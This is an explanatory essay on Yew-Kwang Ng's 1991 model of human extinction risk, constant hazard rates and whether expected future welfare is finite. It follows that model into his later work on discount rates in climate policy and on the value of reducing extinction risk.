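# Yew-Kwang Ng's 1991 model of extinction risk and future hazard rates

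## The question Ng asked in 1991

Yew-Kwang Ng is an economist who works mainly on welfare economics, the study of how to judge policies by their effects on people's well-being. He was at Monash University in Australia when he published *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious* (1991) in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*. In the article, Ng asked how large a guaranteed gain must be to make a measure worth taking if the measure also slightly raises the chance of human extinction.

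Ng's examples are nuclear power, environmental protection and genetic engineering. To deal with such cases he wrote down a small model in which future welfare counts only in proportion to the chance that somebody will be there to enjoy it. The model also bears on a much later dispute, in which the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the idea that reducing extinction risk today has astronomical value. (One online bibliography lists the article, with the same abstract, as Ng (1993), volume 10 of the journal. That appears to be an error: the journal's own page gives volume 8, 1991, pages 79–88.)

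### What survival is worth

Two terms from the statistics of lifetimes help explain the model. The *hazard rate* is the probability of extinction per year, or per century, given that humanity has survived until then. The *survival function* gives the probability, as of today, that humanity will still exist at each future date. If the hazard rate is 10% per century, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one century, an 81% chance of surviving two (90% of 90%) and a 72.9% chance of surviving three. The survival function falls even though the hazard rate is constant, because humanity has to survive each century in turn.

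*Expected welfare* is total future welfare, with each moment weighted by the probability that humanity survives to it. Suppose each century humanity completes is worth 100 units of welfare. If survival were certain, three centuries would be worth 300 units. With a hazard rate of 10% per century, they are worth 90 + 81 + 72.9 = 243.9 units. Ng applies the same weighting to an unlimited future and describes expected welfare as "our welfare through to infinity discounted by the uncertainty of our continued survival". In the article he speaks of an "uncertainty discount" and never uses the term "hazard rate".

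Ng first argues that whether a gain is worth a risk of extinction depends on how bad extinction would be. That depends on the value of continued survival, which in turn depends on expected welfare. Ng himself is a welfarist, so he goes further in a footnote and takes the value of survival to be *equal* to expected welfare. *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (Ng 1990) describes welfarism as roughly the belief that an act or policy is ultimately good or bad only because of its effect on individuals' well-being; utilitarianism adds that acts and policies should be judged by the sum of that well-being. Readers of the 1991 article only have to agree that welfare is one important consideration.

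Suppose a measure brings a sure gain of G units but lowers the probability of survival by p (the symbols are not Ng's). If expected welfare is V, the measure is worth taking when G is greater than p × V, so for a given gain and risk, the answer depends on the size of V. If V is 1,000,000 units, a one-in-a-million risk lowers expected welfare by one unit, and almost any decent gain will outweigh that loss.

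Ng simplifies the problem by treating humanity as a single agent that maximizes its expected welfare for ever, except in the part of the article where he sets the present generation's interests against those of future generations. In reality, nations and short-lived individuals make the decisions, and they pass harms on to one another and to their descendants. Ng also leaves out the welfare of non-human animals, or holds it constant, which is a larger omission than it looks for an economist who later proposed the field of "welfare biology".

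### Two grades of caution

The two grades of caution in the title differ in kind. Someone who is *extremely cautious*, in Ng's sense, refuses anything that may lower the probability of survival, however small the risk, unless the gain is infinite. Ng gives no equally formal definition of *very cautious*, but his usage makes the meaning clear enough. Expected welfare is enormous but finite, so a risk of extinction is very bad but sometimes worth taking.

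If expected welfare, V, is a million units, a gain of 100 units justifies a risk of up to one in ten thousand, and if V is a trillion, up to one in ten billion. The acceptable risk shrinks as V grows, but as long as V is finite, some risk is small enough to take. If V is infinite, no risk is acceptable, a position Ng calls extreme caution. The choice between the two grades therefore depends on whether expected welfare is finite.

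Ng also allows for a mixed case, in which expected welfare is finite for beings like us but would be infinite if our descendants transformed themselves, for instance by genetic engineering, into creatures capable of far more happiness. We would then have to be extremely cautious about every measure except those related to the transformation, about which we should still be very cautious. He doesn't explain the difference. Presumably it is because work on the transformation might destroy the chance of infinite welfare but is also the only way to achieve it, so both the potential gain and the potential loss are infinite.

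Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, the notes to an interview with Ng for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the 1991 article on a reading list headed "Why we should be extremely cautious about existential risks". The heading is fair in everyday English but could mislead readers, because in Ng's terms extreme caution is the position he thinks his argument frees us from.

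### The dilemma of an infinite future

In the second section of the article, Ng argues against simply accepting that the future might be infinitely valuable and being as careful as that requires. His reason is that people care about future generations to a limited degree, which isn't possible if the future's value is infinite.

Ng treats all future generations as one group for simplicity and describes this partial concern for them with a single number, N. The present generation is just willing to give up one unit of its own welfare if future people gain N units, where N is greater than 1 but finite. This is equivalent to giving future welfare a weight of α = 1/N. A generation with α = 1 is perfectly moral, in that it counts future welfare the same as its own, and a generation with α = 0 cares only about itself.

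Ng used the same device for individuals in his 1990 defence of utilitarianism, where a person's preferences are the sum of their own welfare and α times everybody else's. He doubts that anyone, even a saint, averages an α of 1 over a long period. He puts his own α somewhere between 0 and 1 but won't reveal it, because philosophers might find it unethically small and economists incredibly large. He also thinks a person can consistently believe that society should maximize total welfare while acting in private life with an α close to zero. This matters for the dilemma because Ng regards partial concern as normal for humans and wants a theory that can accommodate it.

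A finite future poses no difficulty. Suppose expected future welfare is 1,000,000 units and N is 10, meaning the present generation counts ten units of future people's welfare as one of its own. A measure with a 0.1% risk of destroying the future reduces expected future welfare by 1,000 units, which the present generation counts as a loss of 100. It will therefore take the risk only for a gain of more than 100 units. A perfectly moral generation would require more than 1,000.

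If expected future welfare is infinite, a 0.1% chance of losing it is an infinite expected loss. Dividing that loss by 10 still leaves an infinite loss.

| N (future units that count as one present unit) | Cost of a 0.1% risk, in present units, if the future is worth 1,000,000 | The same cost if the future is worth infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfectly moral) | 1,000 | infinite |
| 10 | 100 | infinite |
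| 100 | 10 | infinite |

The generation's bias towards itself makes a hundredfold difference in the middle column but none in the right-hand column, where the loss from extinction is infinite. A generation that cares about the future at one hundredth of the full rate therefore has to behave, wherever extinction is at stake, exactly as if it were perfectly moral. Reducing the risk from a thousandth to a billionth doesn't change this, because the expected loss is still infinite. The only exception is a generation with no concern at all for the future. Ng asks how, if this is so, the present generation could put its bias into practice.

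According to Ng, the paradox arises for utilitarians and also for people who value other things besides welfare, as long as those other things stay the same or don't change by enough to offset an infinite loss. The argument does depend on the rule of multiplying welfare by probability. Ng assumes that rule here and cites an earlier paper of his for the defence, so a reader who thinks the rule fails for minute probabilities of vast losses will not accept the argument.

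### Three ways out

One way out would be for the present generation to decide directly how much welfare it wants in return for a given probability of destroying the future, such as x units for a 0.1% risk, without measuring the future in units of welfare. Ng objects that this is inconsistent with the generation's other preferences, though it sounds reasonable and people may well think about such risks this way. When nothing is uncertain, the generation still gives up one unit of its own welfare for N units of future welfare, so it treats future welfare as worth something. If it accepts the 0.1% risk for a finite x, it gives up an infinite amount of expected future welfare for a finite reward.

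Because of the clash, the generation misses a trade that would benefit both itself and posterity. If N = 10 and x = 50, the generation loses 50 units by turning down the risk. To make up for this, it can keep 60 units that it would otherwise have sacrificed for posterity, which leaves it 10 units better off. Posterity loses 600 units but escapes an infinite expected loss, so it is better off too, and would be even if it lost 600 million. In Ng's terms, the generation has raised both N and x, because it demands more future benefit for each sacrifice and more compensation for running the risk.

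This version of the bargain assumes that the generation has some sacrifices to cancel. Ng simply says that such a change is always feasible while N and x are both finite. If he is right, the generation can never settle on finite values for both, because another swap would always benefit both sides. It could stop only at an infinite N, which means no concern for the future, or an infinite x, which means extreme caution.

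A second way out appeals to the arithmetic of infinity. If the future has infinite value, subtracting any finite amount leaves it infinite, so perhaps nothing finite that we do to future people matters and N might as well be infinite. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) treats a similar argument as a serious threat to every theory that adds up value across the world. If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, no human act changes either total, so all acts are morally equal under such a theory, a result he calls infinitarian paralysis.

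Ng replies that the argument would work if each future generation enjoyed infinite welfare, but clearly none will. An infinite total could only come from adding up finite levels of welfare over endless time. So if a small sacrifice on our part would greatly improve the lives of the next three generations without affecting anybody later, it is worth making for anyone with any concern for the future, whatever the grand total. Ng presents this as common sense and offers no general rule for comparing infinite totals. Bostrom discusses a principle, due to the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, that gives such a rule for cases like this. Roughly, one world is better than another with the same people and times if it contains more welfare over every large enough finite portion. By this principle, a world with three happier generations and no other differences is better.

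The reply preserves ordinary concern for future generations but does not resolve the dilemma about extinction. Extinction would remove the infinite remainder of the series, and no finite gain to anyone could make up for even a small chance of that.

The last way out is what economists call a lexicographic ordering. The present generation would maximize its own welfare and consider future welfare only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The generation could then keep its bias even with an infinite future, because no amount of future welfare could outweigh one unit of present welfare.

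Ng thinks such lexicographic orderings, in which concern for future people can break a tie but never justify even the slightest sacrifice, are irrational. If we have some concern for future people, a big enough benefit to them should be worth some sacrifice of ours. If we have none, we should be indifferent to their fate even when helping them requires no sacrifice.

The standard argument for lexicographic preferences, which Ng takes from a 1960 article by Chipman, is that no number of trinkets would persuade a starving man to part with a bowl of rice. That may be true, but Ng objects that a bowl is a large unit. If the preference were truly lexicographic, no number of trinkets would persuade the man to give up even a minute fraction of one grain, which is very hard to believe of anyone who likes trinkets at all. Ng accepts that a strict ranking may be a tolerable approximation when one good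 matters enormously more than another.

Ng's argument against strict rankings is a good one, though it is more an appeal to plausibility than a proof. Ng doesn't mention that it also applies to an extremely cautious agent, who has a lexicographic ordering too, ranking survival first and using finite gains only to break ties. Bostrom calls this pattern the "fanaticism problem" and warns that theories that give infinite goods strict priority over finite ones may have strongly counterintuitive consequences. If strict rankings are as unreasonable as Ng says, that is another reason to be uncomfortable with an infinite future.

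After rejecting the ways out of the moral dilemma, Ng concludes that it remains unless the expected welfare of the future is finite, and he spends most of the remaining pages on whether it is. That is the article's main question. Its subtitle is "On the finiteness of our expected welfare", and Ng (2011), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, later wrote that it had "focused on the dilemma" that arises if expected welfare sums to infinity. Ng barely addresses how much a given reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth, even though the model he built to show that expected welfare is finite contains most of what one would need to answer that.

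## Ng's 1991 model of survival and expected welfare

Ng asks whether expected welfare is finite. He disputes the argument that, because human society goes on after individuals die, total welfare must be infinite if every future moment contains some. He replies that nobody can be certain society will go on for ever. The sun will eventually run out, and a collision with another celestial body could kill everyone well before then. If the universe is a closed system, the second law of thermodynamics rules out endless life in it, though Ng adds that nobody knows whether it is closed. The value of the future therefore depends on the shape of the survival function.

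### Three survival curves

For a newborn child, the survival function stays high for decades and then drops steeply between about 65 and 85. Ng sketches three possible curves for humanity:

- A constant hazard rate. The probability of survival falls by the same proportion every year.
- About a thousand dangerous years, followed by relative safety. The curve falls steeply and then levels off.
- Relative safety until the sun runs out, when humanity almost certainly perishes. The curve stays nearly flat and then drops off a cliff.

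Ng sees no strong reason to expect either a thousand dangerous years or a long period of safety while the sun lasts. Nuclear war may threaten us now, but something much more destructive may threaten us in a thousand years. The sun's failure is also a danger, but many other things could destroy humanity first, and by the time the sun fails our descendants may have replaced it or moved to a planet orbiting a younger star. Since we know so little, Ng thinks it is more appropriate to expect a constant hazard rate, which he notes also makes the mathematics much easier. In his 2011 paper on climate change, he still used a constant rate "for simplicity" and allowed that the true rate might vary.

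Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* also assumes a constant hazard rate in its model of the far future, partly on similar grounds. Most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so even if those risks decline, new ones may replace them. But Tarsney also chooses a constant rate because he wants unfavourable assumptions for testing longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Ng's argument requires actually expecting the rate to be constant, which is more demanding.

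### Life expectancy under a constant hazard rate

If the hazard rate is r, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The probability that extinction comes in a short interval dt around t is r × e^(−rt) × dt. Multiplying each possible date by its probability and adding up the results gives humanity's life expectancy:

∫ t × r × e^(−rt) dt (from 0 to infinity) = 1/r

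Ng also defines a half-life, the length of time that humanity has an even chance of surviving. Setting e^(−rx) equal to 1/2 gives x = ln 2 / r, which is about 69.3% of life expectancy. If r is 0.1% a year, life expectancy is 1,000 years and the half-life is 693 years. Life expectancy is longer than the half-life because a minority of possible futures last a very long time. Humanity has a 37% chance of reaching its life expectancy.

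| Hazard rate per year | Life expectancy (years) | Half-life (years) | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6,931 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Ng thinks a rate of 1% or more is unreasonable, since it would imply a more than 99.99% chance of extinction within a thousand years. His own guess is "perhaps about 0.01%", which he doesn't derive.

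Life expectancy also equals the area under the survival curve, because each future year adds the probability that humanity survives to reach it. So if every year of human existence is worth one unit of welfare, expected welfare equals life expectancy in years. The hazard rate then works exactly like a discount rate on future welfare, which is why Ng uses the term "uncertainty discount".

The total depends heavily on the choice of curve. To illustrate with figures that are not Ng's, a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives 1,000 expected years. If the rate is instead 0.1% for the first thousand years and 0.001% thereafter, the first thousand years contribute 632 expected years. Humanity has a 37% chance of surviving that period, after which it can expect another 100,000 years, and this adds 36,788 expected years. The total is about 37,400 years, although the two futures are equally dangerous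 for the first thousand years. A measure that carries a given one-off risk of extinction today would therefore reduce expected welfare by 37 times as much in the second future.

If humanity were completely safe until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable, its expected survival time would be far longer still. Tarsney estimates that a hotter sun might do this in roughly 500 million years at the earliest, which would give humanity 500 million expected years. Such a long survival would require an extraordinarily low hazard rate. Even at one in 100 million per year, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long.

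### From ignorance to a constant rate

Ng prefers the constant rate because we know very little about our future survival. It isn't clear that our ignorance supports this choice. Suppose we are sure the hazard rate is constant but think it equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% a year. Life expectancy is 1,000 years in one case and 10,000 in the other, so overall it is 5,500. A constant hazard at the average of the two rates, 0.055%, gives a life expectancy of only 1,818 years.

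The two answers differ because we should average the probability of survival, not the rate. If the rate is the higher one, extinction will probably come early, so a civilization that survives into the distant future almost certainly faces the lower one. Someone who is unsure which of two constant rates is correct should therefore expect a rate that falls over time. In the example, the expected hazard rate starts at 0.055% a year and, given survival until then, falls to 0.036% in year 1,000 and 0.011% in year 5,000.

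Economists know this result from work on interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved that if the correct discount rate is uncertain, the rate to use for more distant times falls towards the lowest one that might be correct. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) gives uncertainty about a constant hazard rate as an example of the situation Weitzman had in mind. Tarsney's explanation of the same effect is that if humanity survives for a long time, that is evidence that the hazard was low all along.

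Uncertainty about the shape of the curve has a similar effect. Someone who is 90% confident in a constant annual risk of 0.1%, and gives the remaining 10% to the thousand dangerous years followed by a rate of 0.001%, should expect about 4,640 years of survival rather than 1,000. Ng would need a reason to think the safer future almost impossible to leave it out of the calculation, though he may well be right that there is no strong reason to believe in it.

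Weitzman's paper came seven years after Ng's, and the correction doesn't refute Ng's main conclusion. If there are only a few candidate rates and all are above zero, expected welfare is still finite. But the correction does mean that using a best guess of the hazard rate, such as Ng's 0.01%, is likely to understate expected welfare, perhaps by a lot.

### Welfare that grows

So far each year has been worth the same. With W(t) for welfare at time t and P(t) for the probability of surviving until then, Ng's general formula for expected welfare is

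EW = ∫ P(t) × W(t) dt (from 0 to infinity)

If the hazard rate is r and welfare grows from its present level W₀ at a constant rate i, the expression inside the integral becomes W₀ × e^((i − r)t). When r is greater than i, this shrinks over time and the total is

EW = W₀ / (r − i)

Growth in welfare therefore offsets part of the hazard. If W₀ is one unit a year and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, expected welfare is 1,000 units without growth, 2,000 with annual growth of 0.05% and 100,000 with annual growth of 0.099%. If growth equals the hazard rate, every future year adds the same amount of expected welfare, so the total is infinite. If growth is faster, each year adds more than the last.

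When Ng wrote, the world's population was growing by more than 1% a year. Income per person was also growing, and most happiness surveys suggested that welfare per person was rising or at least not falling. Ng therefore estimated that total welfare was growing by more than 1% a year, a hundred times his guess for the hazard rate. With these figures, the formula gives an infinite total, which would bring back the dilemma in which the present generation cannot act on its limited concern for posterity.

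Ng calculates welfare as the average per person times the number of people. He notes that if only the average mattered, it would be easier to show that the total is finite, since population growth would not affect it.

### Limits on matter and brains

Ng emphatically rejects the idea that expected welfare is infinite, because growth of 1% a year cannot last. At that rate, the population would be about 2.7 × 10⁸⁶ times as large after 20,000 years. Human bodies alone would then need more matter than exists within 20,000 light-years, the furthest anyone could have travelled at the speed of light.

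A faster start or a denser region of space wouldn't delay the limit for long. If matter is spread more or less evenly, doubling the travel time doubles the radius that spaceships can reach and multiplies the reachable matter by eight. As the travel time doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 years, a population growing at 1% a year would multiply by another 2.7 × 10⁸⁶. Much slower growth would also hit the limit, only later. This includes growth of 0.001% a year, which Ng suggests some people might consider lower than a reasonable hazard rate.

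Later cosmology tightens the limit. Ng assumed that reachable matter would keep growing with the cube of time. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, the accelerating expansion of space means that nothing we send out can ever reach galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. That leaves about 20 billion galaxies, and a civilisation travelling at the speed of light would reach 99% of them within 100 billion years. Ord puts the total mass and energy of this region at around 10⁵³ kilograms. Five billion people weighing 50 kilograms each, multiplying at 1% a year, would exceed that in less than 10,000 years. Ord warns that these limits may not hold if the standard cosmological model is wrong, in particular if the expansion isn't accelerating.

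The calculation also depends on welfare per person, which might grow too. Ng argues that an unmodified human brain can only enjoy so much happiness, however good its circumstances. He thinks genetic engineering, or some means we can't yet imagine, might raise that limit a hundred, a million or even a trillion times, but not infinitely. Consciousness needs matter organised into something as complex as a brain. Natural selection tends to weed out unnecessary size, so our brains are probably not much bigger than their functions require. Engineers might make them somewhat more efficient, or devote more of their capacity to well-being, but eventually more happiness would need a bigger brain and therefore more matter, which is subject to the same limit.

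This is the most speculative part of the case, and Ng says as much. Minds that run on computers would raise a difficulty he doesn't discuss, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. Ord points out that a civilisation could therefore get vastly more computation out of the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. But the temperature reaches a floor after about 1.4 trillion years, so for a fixed supply of energy even this gain is finite. (Ord notes one possible exception: if a civilisation could extract usable energy from dark energy, its supply would grow without bound as space expands.)

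Once growth is limited in this way, any constant hazard rate above zero makes total expected welfare finite. If yearly welfare grows with the cube of time, the total is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the hazard rate, so cutting r to a tenth multiplies the total by ten thousand. Averaging hazard rates also becomes a much more serious mistake. With equal credence in rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, using the average rate understates the total about threefold when yearly welfare is constant, and about 460-fold when it grows with the cube of time.

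Total expected value is also finite in Tarsney's more detailed model, which allows for the high density of stars in the Milky Way. This would hold even if the universe could support life for ever, because any constant hazard eventually outweighs polynomial growth. The model assumes that our descendants start settling the galaxy a thousand years from now at a tenth of the speed of light. With Ng's guess of a 0.01% annual hazard, expected value per year peaks about 30,000 years after settlement begins, and 99% of the total arrives within about 100,000 years.

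### When the total is still infinite

Even with a limit on welfare per year, expected total welfare is finite only if the probability of survival falls fast enough, since an endless series of years at the limit would add up to infinity. Ng's opening reply, that we can't be certain of our immortality, is therefore too weak to make expected welfare finite. If humanity had a 1% chance of lasting for ever, expected welfare would be 1% of infinity, which by Ng's own reasoning is still infinite. His constant hazard rate avoids the problem because it makes the chance of lasting for ever zero. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on an assumption he adopted partly for mathematical convenience.

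If the hazard rate is instead 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, humanity has about an 81% chance of never going extinct, and its expected welfare is infinite even if welfare never rises above its present level. Expected welfare can also be infinite if the hazard rate falls more slowly. If the rate is 1/t per year at year t (one in a thousand at year 1,000, for example), humanity is certain to go extinct eventually, but its life expectancy is infinite. If the rate is 2/t, life expectancy is finite. If welfare grows as the cube of time, the rate would have to stay above 4/t for expected welfare to be finite.

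Uncertainty alone can produce a curve of this kind, even if the true hazard rate is constant. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, which deals with how people and animals value delayed rewards, describes a result by Sozou. For one particular spread of beliefs about the hazard rate, which extends down to zero and has an average of k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). If k is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 years, a 9% chance of surviving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. The first million years contribute about 6,900 expected years of survival, the first billion contribute about 13,800, and the total grows without limit. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* describes a similar problem in climate economics, where the expected discounted harm from warming approaches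 infinity if the right discount rate might be arbitrarily close to zero.

Expected welfare is therefore finite only if the hazard rate doesn't fall too fast or if physical limits eventually end life anyway. There is a decent case that they will. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal life for conscious material beings is implausible in any universe, though it leaves open some exotic escapes, such as sending information into another universe. But the limits it describes are more than 10⁵⁰ years away. If humanity had a 1% chance of surviving for 10⁵⁰ years, its life expectancy would be at least 10⁴⁸ years, compared with 10,000 on Ng's guess. Expected welfare would then be finite, but so large that almost no ordinary gain would justify even a minute risk to it, and being very cautious would be hard to distinguish in practice from being extremely cautious.

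### Ng's verdict

Ng calls it "an inevitable conclusion" that our total welfare cannot be infinite, even in the far future. In his terms, we should therefore be very cautious but not extremely cautious.

Ng thought expected welfare would remain finite even if we transformed ourselves. The mixed case, in which expected welfare is infinite only for our transformed descendants, doesn't arise if enhanced brains face the same limits on matter. In his view, the prospect of transformation makes the future worth far more, but still a finite amount, so we should accept less risk for a given gain, though still some. He thought that attempting such a transformation in the near future would probably be disastrous.

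## How Ng later tied hazard rates to the value of reducing risk

Ng's 1991 formula also implies how much it is worth giving up to remove a risk of extinction. The derivation below is not in his article.

Suppose humanity faces an immediate danger, and some measure raises its chance of surviving that danger by one percentage point. The measure is worth 1% of the expected welfare after the danger. If welfare stays at its present level and the hazard rate afterwards is r per year, that expected welfare is 1/r years of present welfare, so the measure is worth 0.01/r years. That is 1 year if r is 1%, 10 years if it is 0.1% and 100 years if it is 0.01%.

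Reducing today's extinction risk is therefore worth more when later hazard rates are low, which contradicts the idea that prevention matters most when the world is most dangerous. If humanity faces a 1% extinction risk every year, it can expect to last only another century, so surviving today's danger gains it little. Cutting the later hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.01% makes a measure that reduces today's risk ten times as valuable if yearly welfare stays constant, and ten thousand times as valuable if welfare grows with the cube of time.

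The calculation assumes that the measure does not affect the later hazard rate. In his 2011 paper on climate change, Ng considered measures that change the hazard rate itself.

### The dispute over Stern's rate

In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for immediate and strong action against climate change. Critics attacked its low discount rate, which greatly affects how much damage in the distant future counts today. At 1.4% a year, a rate the review used, $1 million of damage 200 years from now counts as about $62,000 today, but at 5% it counts as only about $58.

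Economists usually build the discount rate for future consumption out of two parts, following work by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s:

discount rate on consumption = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, discounts future welfare itself. Ng agrees with Stern that a unit of welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. Both hold that the only good reason for a positive δ is that future people may never exist, which makes δ the hazard rate.

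Stern set δ at 0.1% a year. Many critics thought this was too low, though some of them may have wanted to discount future welfare simply because it is in the future, not because of extinction. Ng thinks it is at least ten times too high. At 0.1%, humanity would probably not last another thousand years, which he finds hard to reconcile with the past. He puts the age of our species at about half a million years, and cites an estimate by the palaeontologist David Raup that vertebrate species last two to four million years on average. Widespread generalists like us usually last longer.

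The record supports Ng on natural dangers. Taken alone, an average lifespan of two to four million years implies a hazard rate 200 to 400 times lower than even Ng's 0.01%. But it is weak evidence about man-made dangers, which hardly existed for most of that time, and Ng accepts that modern technology may have raised the risk. He thinks it highly likely that humanity will cope with global warming, if imperfectly, unless it insists on business as usual, though this is a judgement rather than an estimate. He also concedes in a footnote that we could only have observed a past in which we survived, so the record may make us look safer than we are.

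By the derivation above, avoiding one percentage point of immediate extinction risk is worth 10 years of present welfare at Stern's hazard rate and at least 100 years at Ng's.

Ng, however, sides with Stern's critics on future consumption and favours discounting it at around 5–6%. Happiness studies suggest that beyond a moderate income, more consumption adds little to a society's happiness, so an extra dollar will do little for our richer descendants. If acting on climate change only traded our consumption for theirs, Ng thinks strong action now would be a mistake.

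Extinction is different because it deprives future people of their whole lives. In the same studies, most people are well above neutral, averaging 7 or more out of 10 in most countries. Preventing extinction therefore means protecting lives that contain a lot of welfare by giving up consumption that adds little to ours, and only the low rate δ applies to those lives. Ignoring everything after the next century or two makes little difference when comparing consumption at 5%, but it leaves out most of the value of preventing extinction.

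Ng's argument relies on his 1991 conclusion that expected welfare is finite, which allows ordinary cost–benefit analysis. If expected welfare were infinite, he writes, the problem would be "intrinsically intractable". He uses the same point against Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which implies that we should be willing to give up all our present consumption to avoid a future catastrophe. According to Ng, that result depends partly on allowing expected welfare to be infinite.

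### Risks we can reduce and risks we can't

The 2011 paper adds a distinction that the 1991 article lacks. If extinction becomes more likely for a reason unrelated to climate, such as a collision with a celestial body, the benefits of climate policy are less likely to materialise and we should sacrifice less for them. If the risk rises because of global warming, we should be willing to sacrifice more to limit warming, since this lowers the probability of extinction. Analysts of climate policy should therefore treat δ as dependent on what we do, not as a given number. Ng writes that to his knowledge nobody else had taken account of this.

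Ng compares the situation to owning a house threatened by bushfires. The greater the threat, the less sense it makes to redecorate the interior, and the more sense it makes to clear the ground outside or use materials that don't burn easily. A reviewer of the paper gave a second example. Low-lying island states are especially threatened by rising seas, so if we take δ as given, they should discount the future more heavily than other countries and do less to fight climate change, which seems backwards.

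Ng then simulates three policies. The hazard rate is 0.01% a year for the first century in all of them.

| | Business as usual | Emission cuts, extinction risk unchanged | Stronger cuts, extinction risk lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth, first century | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Consumption growth, second century | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
| Hazard rate, second century | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
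| Hazard rate, all later years | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Expected utility, first century | 107.88 | 92.50 | 88.80 |
| Expected utility, second century | 94.77 | 91.80 | 91.43 |
| Expected utility, all later years | 3,208.87 | 3,211.33 | 4,834.04 |
| Total | 3,411.52 | 3,395.63 | 5,014.27 |

In Ng's analysis, emission cuts that only trade present consumption for future consumption slightly reduce expected utility. When the cuts also lower the hazard rate, total expected utility is 47% higher than under business as usual, although people in the first two centuries are worse off.

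The whole gain comes after year 200. By then, consumption per person is the same under the stronger cuts as under business as usual, so the gain is entirely due to the stronger cuts lowering the long-run hazard rate from 0.04% to 0.03%. Ng assumes that population growth and better technology together add 0.01% a year to welfare for ever. By the 1991 formula, W₀/(r − i), the largest component of the last period's value is therefore 1/(0.04% − 0.01%), or 3,333 units, under business as usual and 1/(0.03% − 0.01%), or 5,000 units, with the stronger cuts.

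Ng's appendix mistakenly restarts both the survival function and the growth in welfare at the beginning of each period. Correcting this raises the totals to about 9,625 for business as usual and 14,428 for the stronger cuts, a gain of 50%. The size of the gain depends on the lower hazard rate lasting forever. If the stronger cuts lowered the hazard rate only during the second century, after which it returned to 0.04%, the corrected total would be about 9,690, less than 1% better than business as usual. Ng doesn't explain why cutting emissions now would make humanity safer in every later century. Thorstad later questioned assumptions of this kind.

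The hazard rates in the simulation are also higher than the ones Ng defends a few pages earlier. If the long-run rate were 0.01% or less, as he believes, and welfare grew by 0.01% a year forever, expected welfare would be infinite and the analysis would break down. He intends the simulation only as an illustration, but it shows that a small change in the hazard rate can outweigh a large change in consumption. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, a later study, also weighs the welfare gained from a lower hazard rate against the welfare lost from lower consumption. In its numerical analysis, too, extinction risk influences the choice of policy more than climate damages do.

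### When more danger means less reason to act

In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng found that an increase in the probability of extinction may make us either more or less willing to reduce it. He called this result unexpected. He was examining the intuition, suggested by the bushfire example, that the bigger a controllable risk is, the more it is worth reducing. He explains the result in a footnote to a lecture, *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng 2018). A higher probability leaves more to reduce, but it also makes the future benefits of reducing it less certain, and either effect can be larger.

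An example with figures that are not Ng's shows both effects. Suppose humanity faces a background risk of 0.01% a year that we can't change, plus a second hazard that some measure would permanently halve. If welfare is constant, the gain equals the extra years humanity can expect to survive.

| Second hazard, per year | Expected years without the measure | Expected years with it | Gain in years |
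|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 6,667 | 8,000 | 1,333 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 6,667 | 1,667 |
| 0.1% | 909 | 1,667 | 758 |
| 1% | 99 | 196 | 97 |

The gain in life expectancy at first rises with the size of the second hazard, because halving a larger hazard removes more risk. The gain peaks at about 1,716 years, when the second hazard is 1.4 times the background risk, and then falls. When the second hazard is 1%, halving it nearly doubles humanity's life expectancy, but only from 99 years to 196, because the remaining half will probably kill everyone before long.

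This pattern depends on the measure halving the hazard, which is a relative reduction. If the measure instead cut the second hazard's annual rate by a fixed 0.001 percentage points, its value would fall steadily as that hazard grew, from 263 years at 0.01% to about 8 years at 0.1%. If it removed the second hazard entirely, its value would always rise with the size of the hazard, because only the background risk would remain to limit the gain. The lesson of the bushfire example, that a greater threat makes protection more worthwhile, therefore holds for measures that eliminate a danger but may not hold for those that leave much of it in place.

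Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a gloomier conclusion from a similar model. They separate the risk of individual death from the risk of human extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future equally for both. For a family line or a society of constant size, births make up for individual deaths, so only the risk of extinction remains in the discount rate, as in Ng's model. They conclude that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, because people become more impatient, except when people believe that a particular intervention would lower the risk.

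But that exception covers almost any serious measure against extinction. With those measures set aside, the paradox mainly concerns investments like the interior decoration of Ng's house. Ng's 2016 result better explains what is left of the paradox. Even a measure that everyone expects to work may lose value as the danger grows, if enough of the danger remains afterwards.

### The 2018 lecture

Ng gave the lecture at Oxford in February 2018, as the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in 2019. In it he proposed two priorities for effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with available resources. These were reducing animal suffering and avoiding human extinction, and he was "quite confident" that avoiding extinction should come first.

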